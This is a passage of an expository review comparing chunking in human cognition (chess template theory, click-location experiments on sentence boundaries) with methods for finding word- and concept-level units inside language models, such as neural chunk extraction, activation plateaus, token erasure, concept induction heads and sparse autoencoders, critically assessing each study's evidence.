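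Gobet and Simon developed this idea into template theory. A template is a large pattern from a familiar type of position, with a fixed core and slots for the details that vary. A template for positions from a common opening might fix the squares of a castled king, several pawns and a knight, with one slot for the bishop's square and another for a small chunk on the other side of the board. A player takes years to learn a template but can fill its slots within seconds. The information is then in long-term memory, so little of it is lost if the player is interrupted.

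Templates also explain the large chunks. In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (1998), Gobet and Simon conceded to Holding, a critic of chunking theory, that the original theory underestimated both the size of chunks and the speed of storage. Template theory sets no fixed limit on chunk size and lowers the estimated capacity of visual short-term memory from about seven items to three. Gobet and Clarkson's results from on-screen experiments fit both changes well.

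The theory is partly implemented in a computer program, CHREST, which learns chunks and templates by scanning a database of games. It recognises a pattern using a network of tests of which pieces stand on which squares, where each result determines the next test. With 300,000 nodes in this network, the program recalled 85 per cent of a position, close to the roughly 90 per cent that masters achieve. It also reproduced the relations between pieces within human chunks.

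These results show that templates could produce a master's recall, but give less reason to think that masters use them. MAPP, an older program without templates, also reproduced the relations within chunks, so those relations cannot be used to decide between the two theories. Gobet and Clarkson also acknowledge that their method was not sensitive enough to pick out the smaller chunks that should make up a large one. If a master places 15 pieces without a long pause, he may have retrieved one template with its slots filled, or several chunks in quick succession. The interference experiments are better evidence for fast storage in long-term memory, but they do not show that the stored information has a core and slots.

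### Whether chunks carry meaning

All these studies describe a chunk by its pieces and their squares. Linhares and Freitas (2010) argue in *Questioning Chase and Simon's (1973) 'Perception in Chess'* that chunks must contain semantic information, because chess is a game of abstractions such as pressure, open lines and old strategies adapted to new situations. They give the example of shifting every piece in a position one or more squares in the same direction. Experts told them the result was still "the very same position", but a memory that stores exact squares would treat it as new.

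Lane and Gobet replied by shifting the pieces in that position. When they moved everything down and to the left, Black had no legal move, so a win for White became a draw. They also shifted another of Linhares and Freitas's positions, in which White gives checkmate because the black king is trapped in a corner. With the king away from the corner, there is no checkmate and Black is winning.

The reply also cites experiments in which players recalled less when researchers swapped quarters of the board or showed positions as mirror images. In another study, players who had learned a checkmating pattern could not apply it to the mirror image. These results are good evidence that chess memory includes the squares pieces stand on. Lane and Gobet concede that encoding exact squares is a handicap in smaller problems. A player who learns that a pawn can capture a knight diagonally in front of it should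 not have to learn this again for the next file.

The data on pauses give little sign of chess meaning within chunks. Gobet and Simon looked at which of the five relations predicted how quickly a player placed the second piece of a pair from the same chunk. The best equation was

predicted pause = 1.754 − 0.287 × colour − 0.266 × type − 0.180 × proximity

Each relation counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The predicted pause is 1.02 seconds for two white pawns on adjacent squares and 1.57 seconds for a white pawn next to a black knight. Attack and defence, the relations that most obviously depend on the rules of chess, did not improve the prediction. Gobet and Simon caution that these relations are uncommon, with attacks in only 2.3 per cent of pairs, and that colour, type and proximity also matter to the meaning of a position.

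Players' own descriptions suggest the opposite. Masters who describe a position from memory often mention the opening or the main plan, but almost never clusters of pieces that defend or attack one another. In a study by Gruber, players could ask questions about a position they had not yet seen. Experts asked about plans and the course of the game, while novices asked where individual pieces stood.

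These reports are consistent with both views. In template theory, a pattern of pieces gives access to plans and likely moves, so a master who recognises the pattern also recalls what it means. Linhares and Freitas hold that the meaning is part of what makes the pieces a unit. The shifting and mirroring experiments do not settle the disagreement, because they keep the same pieces and change only their squares. A better test would compare positions that share a strategic idea but few pieces or squares with positions that look alike but call for different plans. If players confused the first kind in memory more often than the second, it would be hard to argue that a chunk is only a pattern of pieces.

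## Recurring activation patterns extracted as chunks

People make sense of a stream of sights and sounds by dividing it into recurring groups, or chunks. In *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) took this idea from psychology, citing Chase and Simon, and proposed dividing a neural network's activity in the same way. They developed the proposal further in *Concept-guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, which they presented at NeurIPS later that year.

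The proposal depends on Wu and colleagues' reflection hypothesis that the activity of a well-trained network mirrors regularities in its training data. If a word recurs in a text, some pattern of activity should recur with it. This is very plausible, but we can infer little from it about how the network computes. A microphone's signal also repeats when somebody repeats a word, but the microphone does not compute with words. A recurring pattern is a functional unit only if later computation depends on it as a whole.

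### Chunks in small networks that read letters

Discrete sequence chunking is the method for networks with only a few neurons. A clustering algorithm sorts each neuron's activity separately into a few numbered levels, so the network's state at any moment becomes a string of digits, one per neuron. The method then finds strings that often follow one another, merges the most frequent pairs into single items, and repeats until no remaining pair is frequent enough.

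Suppose a network with two neurons reads the sequence EABCDEEABCDEABCD, and its state is 00 on E, 02 on A, 11 on B, 20 on C and 21 on D. The sequence of states is

00 02 11 20 21 00 00 02 11 20 21 00 02 11 20 21

The method treats the most frequent state, 00, as background and never merges it. The pair 02 11 occurs three times, so the method merges it into one item. That item is always next to 20, so the method merges those two, then merges the result with 21. The 16 states are now seven items, four background states and three copies of a chunk that corresponds to ABCD.

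The states in this example depend only on the current letter. A network with no memory would therefore yield the same four-letter chunk, just because the text repeats ABCD.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Their networks had 12 hidden neurons and learned to predict the next letter in sequences where ABCD appeared among Es or among random letters. In one network, the hidden state was the string 221103343111 on A, 213211131132 on B, and many different strings on E. A look-up table from strings to letters identified every letter in a test sequence. This is unsurprising because the current letter helps determine the hidden state.

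A comparison with untrained networks is more informative. It used sequences containing the words AB, ABCD and CDAB, so the best prediction after a letter depended on what came before it. Over ten runs, trained networks went through more distinct states than untrained ones and had more recurring chunks. The number of chunks needed to cover a sequence was close to the number of words in it. Training evidently adds patterns of activity, which probably distinguish identical letters in different contexts. But the method also found chunks in untrained networks, so extracting a chunk is not in itself evidence that a network has learned one. The trained networks' dictionaries were larger than the real vocabulary. Wu and colleagues suggest that a network may have several patterns for one word, or that the clustering may have used too many levels.

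They also trained networks on sequences with nested words, made by joining shorter words. Deeper nesting led to more and larger chunks. A network without memory would probably show the same trend, since a text with a larger vocabulary contains more kinds of repetition.

To find out whether hidden states affect predictions, Wu and colleagues took a network that had read E and then A and was about to predict B. They replaced its hidden state with the one it normally has after A, B or C, and gave it B, C or D as the next letter. The prediction changed to C, D or E, as it should. However, they replaced the state of all 12 neurons at once, so the test can't show which neurons belong together. They also changed the input letter along with the hidden state. If ABCD is the only word in the sequence, C always follows B, and in the equations of the earlier paper the output layer receives the current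 letter directly. The network might therefore have predicted C even with the wrong hidden state. Changing the letter and the state separately would have shown whether the state affected the prediction.

A transfer experiment gives better evidence. Two identical networks learned the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, then continued training on a new word, ABCDLMN, which joins ABCD to the last three letters of JKLMN. After ABCD, a network would normally predict E. In one network, whenever D appeared, the researchers replaced the hidden state with the one recorded when K followed J, which made the network predict L. This network predicted the new word more accurately than the other.

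A state recorded in one word can therefore have the same effect in another, which is part of what reuse requires. But the researchers chose the state and the timing, so they supplied the right answer where the network would have made a mistake. The other network got worse when the new word appeared, so it wasn't reusing the old state on its own.

### Averaging the activity for a word

Each layer of LLaMA-3-8B, the main language model in both papers, produces an activation with 4,096 entries, and clustering every neuron separately becomes expensive at that size. For large networks, Wu and colleagues define an activation chunk by a subset C of the neurons in a layer, an average pattern m over those neurons, and a limit Δ on how far an activation may stray from the pattern. An activation h contains the chunk if

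(1/d) Σ (hᵢ − mᵢ)² ≤ Δ

The sum runs over the neurons in C, and d is the number of neurons in the whole layer. The patterns over C that satisfy this condition form a ball around m. Neurons outside C can take any value, much as a chess chunk fixes the pieces on a few squares and leaves the other squares unspecified.

Population averaging finds such a ball for a word the researcher has chosen, such as "cheese". It averages the activations at the last token of each occurrence of the word in a training text. A neuron belongs to C if it stays within a set tolerance of its average at every occurrence. Δ is the largest deviation among the training occurrences. The method repeats this for 40 tolerances, from 2 down to about 0.0003, and keeps the one that best separates "cheese" from everything else in the training text.

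Suppose a layer has four neurons and "cheese" occurs three times, with activations (2.0, 0.1, −1.0, 3.0), (2.2, 1.5, −1.1, 3.1) and (1.8, −0.7, −0.9, 2.9). The average is (2.0, 0.3, −1.0, 3.0). With a tolerance of 0.3, the second neuron is excluded because it differs from its average by as much as 1.2, and the other three form C. The largest deviation sets Δ = (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01)/4 = 0.015. A new activation of (2.1, 5.0, −1.0, 3.1) has a deviation of 0.005, which is below Δ, so it contains the chunk whatever its second entry is. An activation of (2.4, 0.3, −1.0, 3.0) does not contain the chunk, because its deviation of 0.04 is above Δ.

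This unit is constructed from a label chosen in advance. The method would produce a ball for any set of positions, even every seventeenth word of a novel, so the existence of a cheese chunk is no evidence about the network. Since Δ is the largest deviation in the training text, the ball always contains all the training occurrences, and tuning the tolerance can only reduce false alarms. It would be more informative if the ball also detected the word in new text.

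The rule for choosing neurons doesn't require them to respond specifically to cheese either. If the fourth neuron in the example is close to 3.0 on every word in the language, it still belongs to the cheese chunk and to the chunks for most other words.

In LLaMA-3-8B, the balls for "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" found these words in new text, with few false alarms in any layer. Both the training and test texts were passages about cheesecake. The method also detected words reliably when Wu and colleagues tested it on the 100 most common English words and on three smaller models with different designs. It worked less well for prepositions than for words with specific meanings. The earlier paper suggests that a network has many patterns for a preposition in different contexts, in which case a single average would fit none of them well.

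These results meet the readability criterion, as a successful probe would, but they may largely reflect which token the model has just read. The earlier paper notes that detection is usually perfect at the embedding layer, which only looks up an activation for each token, and that early layers do better than later ones. Wu and colleagues think later layers do worse because they distinguish more contexts. But layers add to the activation they receive, so a trace of the original token can persist without any later layer using it.

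Wu and colleagues also compared their chunks with a sparse autoencoder trained on LLaMA-3, using its most active features for each word as detectors. The chunks detected the words better. However, each chunk was a pattern over many neurons, fitted to a labelled word, while the autoencoder's features were tested individually and had been learned without labels. A probe trained on the same labels or a combination of several features would be a fairer comparison. Better detection also doesn't show that the network uses the chunk.

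The earlier paper also averaged activity just after the word and just before it, to look for memory and prediction. The patterns for "cheese" as the current word, a past word and an upcoming word were clearly different, and fewer neurons took part in predicting it. A chunk found by this method is therefore at most a pattern for having just read the word, rather than a general unit for cheese.

### Chunks for a type of story

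Population averaging can also use labels more abstract than words. Wu and colleagues used 20 training stories that followed a schema in which somebody goes to a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts. Another 13 stories did not follow the schema, including one in which the narrator microwaves leftovers, eats on the couch and looks at a phone. The researchers averaged activations at the ends of sentences to get a chunk for the schema, then tested it on 33 new stories. The chunk was active in the 18 stories that followed the schema but not in the other 15.

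Evidence that the model recognises the order of events would be much more interesting than evidence that it detects "cheese", but the two kinds of story also differ in vocabulary. The schema stories mention shops and purchases and tend to end with a smile or a comment about liking the food, right before the position where the researchers measured activity, so a detector of happy endings might do well on this test. Better control stories would contain the same events in a different order, so that the narrator smiles, takes a bite and then buys the muffin. The test is also small, with 33 stories, so each mistake changes the accuracy by three percentage points.

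### Inserting and zeroing the "cheese" pattern

To test whether chunks influence output, Wu and colleagues set the neurons in a chunk to their average values at one position in a prompt and let LLaMA-3 continue. When the prompt was "Hello, how are you doing?", the unaltered model introduced itself as a law student who loved art and literature. With the cake chunk set this way, it wrote about whether all cakes are sweet. With the cheese chunk, one reply began "Yes, I am talking about cheese". They also set the neurons in a word's chunk to zero in prompts likely to elicit that word, which could keep the model from producing it.

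The patterns therefore influence the output. Whether they do so as units depends partly on how many of the layer's 4,096 neurons a chunk contains. If it contains most of them, inserting it is almost the same as patching in a whole activation from a text about cheese. The model would then continue as if it had just read "cheese", regardless of exactly which neurons the method had selected. Researchers could test the selection by inserting the average values of the neurons that the method left out. If those also made the model talk about cheese, there would be little reason to treat the selected neurons as special. To test whether the selected neurons work together, researchers could insert each half of the pattern separately and check whether the whole pattern has a larger effect than the two halves' effects added together.

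The earlier paper illustrates the interventions with examples of generated text. It does not report, in its main text or appendices, how often the interventions succeeded, what else they changed, or what happened with random patterns of the same size. The conference slides add a chart of "Grafting Effectiveness" with N = 100 and state that inserting chunks works for many concepts and types of prompt, but their text describes no random control.

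Comparisons with random patterns matter more for zeroing than for inserting. Inserting an arbitrary pattern is unlikely to make a model talk about cheese, so if the extracted pattern does, the effect is fairly specific. But many kinds of damage could stop a model from producing one particular word. To show that zeroing removes cheese and little else, the researchers would need to compare it with zeroing the same number of other neurons with similar activity, and check that the model can still write fluently about milk after the cheese neurons are zeroed.

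### A dictionary learned without labels

The third method, unsupervised chunk discovery, needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of patterns, each covering all the neurons in a layer, and compares each activation with the entry closest to it in direction. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two patterns that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Training minimises

loss = −average of (highest cosine similarity between the activation and any entry)

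Wu and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2,000 entries for each layer of LLaMA-3 on activations from Jane Austen's *Emma*. Some entries responded to commas and others to adjectives, especially in early layers.

This method avoids building a word into the unit, but it assigns every activation to some entry, and would do so even if the activations formed no clusters. The fit was also loose. In the tenth layer, the similarity between an activation and its best entry was typically about 0.5, so the entry accounted for only about a quarter (0.5 squared) of the activation's squared length.

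To interpret the entries, the earlier paper labelled the first 5,000 words of the novel by part of speech and found the entry that correlated best with each label. Some correlations were very strong, and one entry responded only to possessive nouns. But the best of 2,000 entries will sometimes match a rare label by chance, and shuffling the labels would show how strong those chance correlations get. The possessive entry might also respond only to the token "'s".

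### Whether the output changes at the edge

If a network treats a ball of activations as one unit, the output should barely change when an activation moves within the ball, but change a lot when it crosses the edge. This is the separation criterion applied to a region of activations, and extracting chunks does not test it. Other researchers have looked for such regions directly.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts and recorded their activations, A and B, after the first layer at the last token. They then moved from one to the other in small steps:

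A + α(B − A), with α going from 0 to 1

At each step, Janiak and colleagues replaced A with the mixture in the first prompt's run and measured how far the activation after the last layer moved from its original value. One pair of prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in either "very" or "in". For this pair, the output hardly changed at first, jumped in the middle and then hardly changed again. When the prompts differed only in whether a cloud of "mist" or "dust" rose from an old book, the output changed at a nearly constant rate. They infer that the first pair lies in two different stable regions and the second pair in one. Other researchers call the ranges where the output hardly changes activation plateaus.

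The jump also appeared in the median over 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books, and it became sharper in larger models and as training went on. In untrained models, the output changed at a nearly constant rate. The boundaries are therefore more likely to be learned than the letter chunks, which the extraction method also found in untrained networks. However, Gemma models did not show the same effect, and in larger Qwen2 models the difference between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller.

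These regions probably don't coincide with word chunks. "Mist" and "dust" are different words, so population averaging would give them separate balls, but they seem to share a stable region because the model predicts similar continuations for them. A single preposition may fall into several regions depending on its context. There is also no particular reason for the output to jump at distance Δ. One odd use of "cheese" in the training text would enlarge the ball without changing the network.

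Another difficulty is that the centre of a ball, as an average of many activations, may be a pattern the network never produces. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) compared real and artificial activations in a small language model in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They pushed each activation in a random direction and recorded how far it could go before the final layer changed by a set amount. Real activations had the widest plateaus, the regions where the final layer changes little. Plateaus were weaker around random points with the same average and correlations between neurons, and around activations assembled from sparse autoencoder features, even when the features were about as rare as those in real activations and at similar angles to each other. So a plateau around a real "cheese" activation would not guarantee one around the average.

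Plateaus could also come from a general resistance to small disturbances that has nothing to do with units. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether plateaus end sooner in directions that correspond to concepts. They obtained these directions by averaging the difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For two directions, they measured how far they had to push an activation along each one alone (a and b) and along mixtures of the two before the output changed by a set amount. If x and y are the two parts of a mixed push at that point, the measurements fit

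(x/a)ᵖ + (y/b)ᵖ = 1

A mixture needs a bigger push than either pure direction if p is above 2, whereas the pure directions have no special status if p is 2. The concept directions averaged a p of 2.42 in Gemma-2-9B, and five other models also gave values above 2. Random directions averaged 2.03. The most useful comparison is with directions made from the differences between randomly paired prompts, because they share the statistics of real activations and lack only the concept. These averaged 2.05.

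The effect is consistent but small. If each pure direction needs a push of 10, an equal mixture of the two needs about 10.6 with p = 2.42, compared with 14.1 if the thresholds were completely independent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true value of p is probably higher, because their directions only approximate the model's own. In a toy network with known features, the measured p fell as they rotated the directions away from those features. They also warn that a high p is not enough to identify a feature, since directions with a high p in preliminary searches did not always behave like features in other ways.

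In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) drew a circle of artificial activations through two real ones, ran all of these through several layers, and measured how far apart neighbouring points ended up. The layers kept points relatively close together near real activations, in areas Finlayson and colleagues call basins. Between two real activations there was usually a barrier where the layers pushed points apart. Pairs of artificial activations with matching statistics mostly shared one basin. Barrier height separated real pairs from artificial ones almost perfectly, with scores between 0.938 and 0.996 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

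Finding boundaries between randomly chosen pairs of activations does not show that those boundaries separate units, because each activation might have its own basin. The evidence that inputs share basins comes from steering. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals fell into one basin along a refusal direction, and activations from compliant answers fell into another. Pushing the activation at a single token into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request.

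Finlayson and colleagues also used the basins to decide how hard to steer a model from English to Chinese. Pushing each activation just far enough to land in the Chinese basin produced 19 per cent fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4 per cent more Chinese ones than a push of fixed strength. The researchers chose the direction in advance, but the network determined where the basin lay along it, and that position helped to predict what the model would do. The equivalent test for a cheese chunk would be to push activations towards the average pattern and see whether the model starts writing about cheese when the activations enter the ball or at some other distance.

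## Boundary effects in sentences, in people and in language models

Chess players' pauses between groups of pieces marked the edges of chunks. Listeners can't pause a sentence, so psychologists studying how people divide up speech needed another sign of a boundary. In the 1960s, Fodor and Bever played a click during a recorded sentence and asked listeners where in the sentence it had occurred. Listeners usually misplaced the click, and the direction of their errors suggested where one part of the sentence ended and the next began.

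### Clicks that drift towards a break

*The Development of Psychological Models for Speech Recognition* (Fodor, Bever and Garrett, 1968) describes the experiment, which used 30 sentences. Each had a main syntactic break, like the one after "whistled" in "The men who whistled were happy". Fodor and Bever made nine copies of each sentence. The click was at the break in one copy, and at four increasing distances before and after it in the other eight. The 36 listeners heard the sentence in one ear and the click in the other, wrote the sentence down and marked where the click had been.

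About 80 per cent of the marks were wrong, and 66 per cent of the wrong ones moved the click towards the break. This held for every sentence and every listener. A general habit of marking clicks too early can't explain it, because clicks came before the break as often as after it. Listeners were also more accurate when the click fell exactly at the break. In *The psychological reality of linguistic segments* (1965), Fodor and Bever concluded that the segments between breaks are units of perception, and that listeners hear clicks closer to the edges because the units resist interruption.

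But a listener who missed the click might mark the most natural gap in the sentence, in which case syntax would affect the guess rather than the hearing. Fodor and colleagues replied that people would then place clicks exactly right as often in sentences as in random strings of words, but they did so less often in sentences. Bever, Hurtig and Handel (1975), in *Response Biases Do Not Account for the Effect of Clause Structure*, measured guessing directly by including sentences that contained no tone. The positions listeners chose for these imaginary tones did not account for the errors toward clause boundaries or the high accuracy there.

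Listeners might also misremember where the click came while they write the sentence down. But random strings, which are harder to remember than sentences, produced smaller errors. Garrett removed the writing by playing each sentence twice with the click in different places and asking whether the two positions were the same. If a nearby break attracts both clicks, listeners should judge the positions to be the same more often. Ten of twelve comparisons went the predicted way, but none was significant on its own, and the effect was weaker than when people wrote the sentences out. Fodor and colleagues suspected that recall enlarges the shift, but Holmes and Forster, in *Click location and syntactic structure*, later found that having to reproduce the sentence did not affect where listeners placed the clicks.

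Speakers often pause or change pitch between clauses, so listeners might be responding to the sound. To test this, Garrett, Bever and Fodor recorded "In order to catch his train George drove furiously to the station" and spliced the part from "George" onwards onto a new opening, "The reporters assigned to". The recording from "George" onwards is identical in both versions, but the main break comes before "George" in the first and after it in the second. In the first version, nine listeners marked the click just before "George" and none just after. In the second, one marked it just before and eleven just after. Across six such pairs, 11 of 12 comparisons went the predicted way.

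Listeners therefore work out the boundary from the sentence, but it is less clear that they process everything between two boundaries as one unit. Holmes and Forster had 40 people press a key as soon as they heard a click, which did not require them to judge where it occurred. People responded faster at the main break than elsewhere, which Holmes and Forster explained by a lower processing load. But a listener who processed a clause word by word, and had little left to do at its end, would also respond faster there.

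The method also gave evidence against some units linguists had proposed. A grammar divides a sentence into phrases within phrases, and Fodor and colleagues first expected a break to attract more clicks the more phrases began or ended there. Two experiments by Bever, Lackner and Kirk contradicted this. Both used 25 twelve-word sentences, and in one a mild electric shock to the wrist replaced the click. Main breaks attracted errors in both experiments. Smaller breaks had no significant effect with the shock and at most a weak one with the click, even with 300 listeners. The number of phrases meeting at a main break also didn't predict how strongly it attracted errors. The evidence supports units about the size of a clause but gives little support to the smaller phrases inside them.

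### Tokens that fade at the end of a word

Language models have a segmentation problem at a smaller scale, because a tokenizer splits the text before the model processes it, often in odd places. The Llama-2-7b tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". If the model computes with words, it has to reassemble them, and it can't finish before a word's last token because each position receives no information from later ones.

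Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, looked for signs of this in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They trained linear probes to use the activation at one position to predict the current token, one of the three before it or the next one. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for the current and previous tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. Accuracy dropped in the same way at the last tokens of some 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia. The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of names, and after a one-token name the probes could still predict the previous token almost perfectly.

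Feucht and colleagues call this erasure, and suggest that the model overwrites the tokens as it forms a representation of the whole word. The drop shows that the end of a word differs from other positions. But the study included no interventions, and a linear probe can fail to detect information that is still present in another form. For example, a model that has identified the word "northeastern" still has the information it needs to produce the four tokens.

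The next step was to use the drop to divide up text. For a sequence of n tokens ending at position q, the erasure score is

score = [drop(q, 0) + Σ ± drop(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

Here drop(t, i) is the decrease from layer 1 to layer 9 in the probability that a probe assigns to the correct token at position t + i. For each token t in the sequence, the sum includes the drops for the two tokens before it (i = −1 and −2). A drop counts as positive if the token at t + i is inside the sequence and negative if it is outside.

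In the phrase "in sunny Hawaii", the tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into "Hawai" and "i". Suppose that at "i", the probability for "i" drops by 0.8 and the probability for "Hawai" drops by 0.7, while every other drop is 0.1. The sequence "Hawai" + "i" has two drops inside it and three that reach outside, so it scores (0.8 + 0.7 − 0.3)/5 = 0.24. The sequence "sunny" + "Hawai" scores (0.1 + 0.1 − 0.3)/5 = −0.02. The algorithm scores every sequence in a document and accepts the one with the highest score. It then keeps accepting the next highest that doesn't overlap with those already chosen, until it has covered the text.

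Feucht and colleagues ran this on 500 Wikipedia articles and kept the multi-token segments that occurred more than once. Llama-2-7b produced about 1,800, of which 44.9 per cent were multi-token words or names. On a more varied collection of text the share was 29.7 per cent. For Llama-3-8b the shares were 5 and 3 per cent respectively. With Llama-2-7b, the method also missed over 98 per cent of the multi-token words in the articles.

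Some of the other segments might be real units. Llama-3-8b has a token vocabulary four times as large as Llama-2-7b's, so it has fewer words to reassemble, and its segments included "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding". But the Llama-2-7b list also contained "enn State", and the best segment in one article for Llama-3-8b was a full stop followed by "After the Games she commented". Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reference list for distinguishing strange units from mistakes.

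### One activation in place of a word

If the last token's activation represents the whole word, it should work in place of that word in another prompt. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested this in Llama-2-7b. They inserted the activation from the last token of a multi-token word in place of X in a new prompt, "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model produced all the tokens of the original word in 64 per cent of cases. The model can evidently still recover tokens that become harder for a linear probe to detect.

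This is stronger evidence than a boundary, because the model used a single activation from one context as a word in another. The method failed to recover 22.6 per cent of the words from any layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", the set of words it can assemble from tokens. Alternatively, the model may represent them in a form that doesn't work as an input.

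They also compared real words with nonwords made by shuffling tokens between words, keeping first tokens first and last tokens last. A simple classifier distinguished the two with 89 per cent accuracy from the last token but only 61 per cent from the second-to-last. Something therefore changes once the word is complete, but this result, like erasure, concerns only what can be read from the activations.

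To find out where the word comes from, Kaplan and colleagues split ordinary one-token words in two ("eat" + "ing") and looked for MLP outputs that resembled the full word's embedding, the activation the word normally starts with. These outputs came from about 5 per cent of the layers. Removing them cut the rate at which the full word could be identified from 85 to 18 per cent, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect. The test is partly circular, because they chose the outputs for resembling the word and then checked whether the activation still resembled it.

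A second test avoids the circularity by measuring how often the model answers a question correctly. The model had to name the capital of a country whose name the researchers had split into two tokens. It was right 88 per cent of the time without ablation, 74 per cent after random ablations, and 41 per cent after ablations of the MLP outputs that resembled the country's name. Later computation evidently depends on those outputs, at least for artificially split names.

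Kaplan and colleagues then replaced multi-token words with single new tokens throughout a text. They built each new token from the word's own internal activation and briefly trained a correction to these tokens, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On Wikipedia text, the model predicted the next token correctly 51.9 per cent of the time, compared with 52.2 per cent before. With the same training, tokens built by averaging the embeddings of the word's pieces reached only 47.3 per cent, so the correction alone can't explain the result. Accuracy fell more on the replaced words themselves, from 32.2 to 28.4 per cent. One activation can therefore replace several tokens and preserve most of the model's accuracy, but some of the information the model had used is lost.

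### How the pieces combine

Replacing a word does not show how its pieces work together. To study this, Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, artificially split words and checked whether the activation at the last piece ended up close to the model's activation for the intact word. The result depends heavily on where the word is split. After "ad" + "vanced", Llama-2-7b predicts continuations such as "technology", much as it does after the intact word. After "advance" + "d", it predicts "raft", as though the "d" began a new word.

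Busigin and Pinter paired successful splits with failed ones that shared a piece, such as "po" + "or", which works well, and "err" + "or", which works badly. They took the second layer's attention output at "or" in the "poor" run and patched it into the "error" run. Over 6,409 such pairs, this closed an average of 53 per cent of the gap between the failed run and a successful reconstruction of the other word. In pairs that shared their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", patching the attention output closed only 1 per cent of the gap, while patching the same layer's MLP output closed 53 per cent.

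Attention carries information about the first piece to the last one, and the MLP combines the two. The attention outputs for "folder" and "food" are nearly the same, yet one reconstruction succeeds and the other fails, so the contribution of "fo" depends on the piece that follows it. This dependence is close to what cohesion requires. Busigin and Pinter found the same split between attention and the MLP in all twelve models they tested, though some models spread it over more layers.

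They also tested for a boundary by patching the second layer's attention output. On a measure that suits both cases, this closed 50.8 per cent of the gap within split words but only 6.2 per cent in ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". However, these two phrases differ little in meaning, so pairs like "black cat" and "fat cat" would make a harder comparison.

Kaplan and colleagues think the MLP retrieves a stored word, but Busigin and Pinter dispute this. When they scaled the MLP's output gradually from zero to its normal strength, the last activation moved smoothly towards the intact word. This is evidence against later layers snapping to the nearest word. It is weaker evidence against retrieval, because a stored word would also fade in smoothly if it were scaled after the MLP retrieved it. Their method also needs a one-token version of each word for comparison, so it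 can't test words like "northeastern" that are always split into several tokens.

### Attention heads that copy whole words

An attention layer contains many attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information between positions. Induction heads, a well-known kind, help a model repeat earlier text one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy a whole word at once.

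Feucht and colleagues tested whether individual attention heads carry more of a word than its next token. For example, a prompt might contain random tokens followed by "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt then repeats the random tokens and the "w", so the model should predict "ax". A second prompt has different tokens in its first half, leaving nothing to copy. They patched one head's output from the first run into the second, at the position just before the repeated "w", and measured whether "ax" became more likely. A head that copied only the next token would carry "w" at that position, so a rise in "ax" suggests that the head carries more of the word. With random tokens in place of a name or word, the largest such effects were at most a third as large.

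The concept induction heads they found tend to attend to the end of a word. Before copying "windowpane", which is split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", these heads attend to "ane", while ordinary induction heads attend to "window". This fits the evidence that the last token represents the whole word.

Feucht and colleagues then ablated each kind of head by replacing its activity with an average. Without the concept heads, Llama-2-7b got worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy text exactly. Ablating the token heads left it able to translate but not to copy nonsense. It could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation. With 32 token heads ablated, the model paraphrased a sentence it was given to copy, dropping "not without pleasure" and changing "comments to" into "comments on". The pattern was similar in two other models but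 less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

The ablations show that the model has separate routes for meaning and for exact tokens, but they are less direct evidence that it groups tokens into words. The researchers scored only the first token of each answer, so they did not test whether the parts of a word disappear together. Ablating concept heads also harmed the translation of one-token words, which have no pieces to group, though the two routes were less distinct for those words.

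Patching between languages comes closer to supporting the unity claim. Feucht and colleagues gave the model one prompt asking it to translate "child" from Spanish to Italian and another asking it to translate a different word from Japanese to Chinese. They patched the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from the first run into the second, and the model tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". The patched outputs carried a meaning that the model could express with different tokens, which also meets part of the reuse criterion. The result doesn't show that any one head or activation contains the whole word, because the researchers moved 80 outputs together and repeated the patch at each new token.

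*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of test to concepts that nobody has listed in advance. Its method proposes a multi-token label for an activation, derives a single direction for that label from the model, and then replaces the direction to check whether the output changes as we would expect from the label. A concept can therefore fail the test even if its label looks sensible. A segment with a high erasure score still needs an intervention before it has been tested in this way.

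## Whether sparse autoencoders find one set of units

Researchers know roughly which words to look for inside a language model, but they have no list of most other things it might represent. Sparse autoencoders raised the hope of producing one automatically. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders on a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return "some idealized set of features", and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser version of it. But they took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

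One of their results favoured the first view. They trained a second model from a different random start, trained a separate autoencoder on it, and looked for each feature's closest match. The median correlation was 0.72 between matched features and 0.46 between matched neurons. The comparison favours features somewhat, because each feature had 4,096 candidate matches and each neuron only 512.

Leask and colleagues defined a canonical set of units as one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They devised one test for completeness and another for atomicity.

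### Moving features between dictionaries

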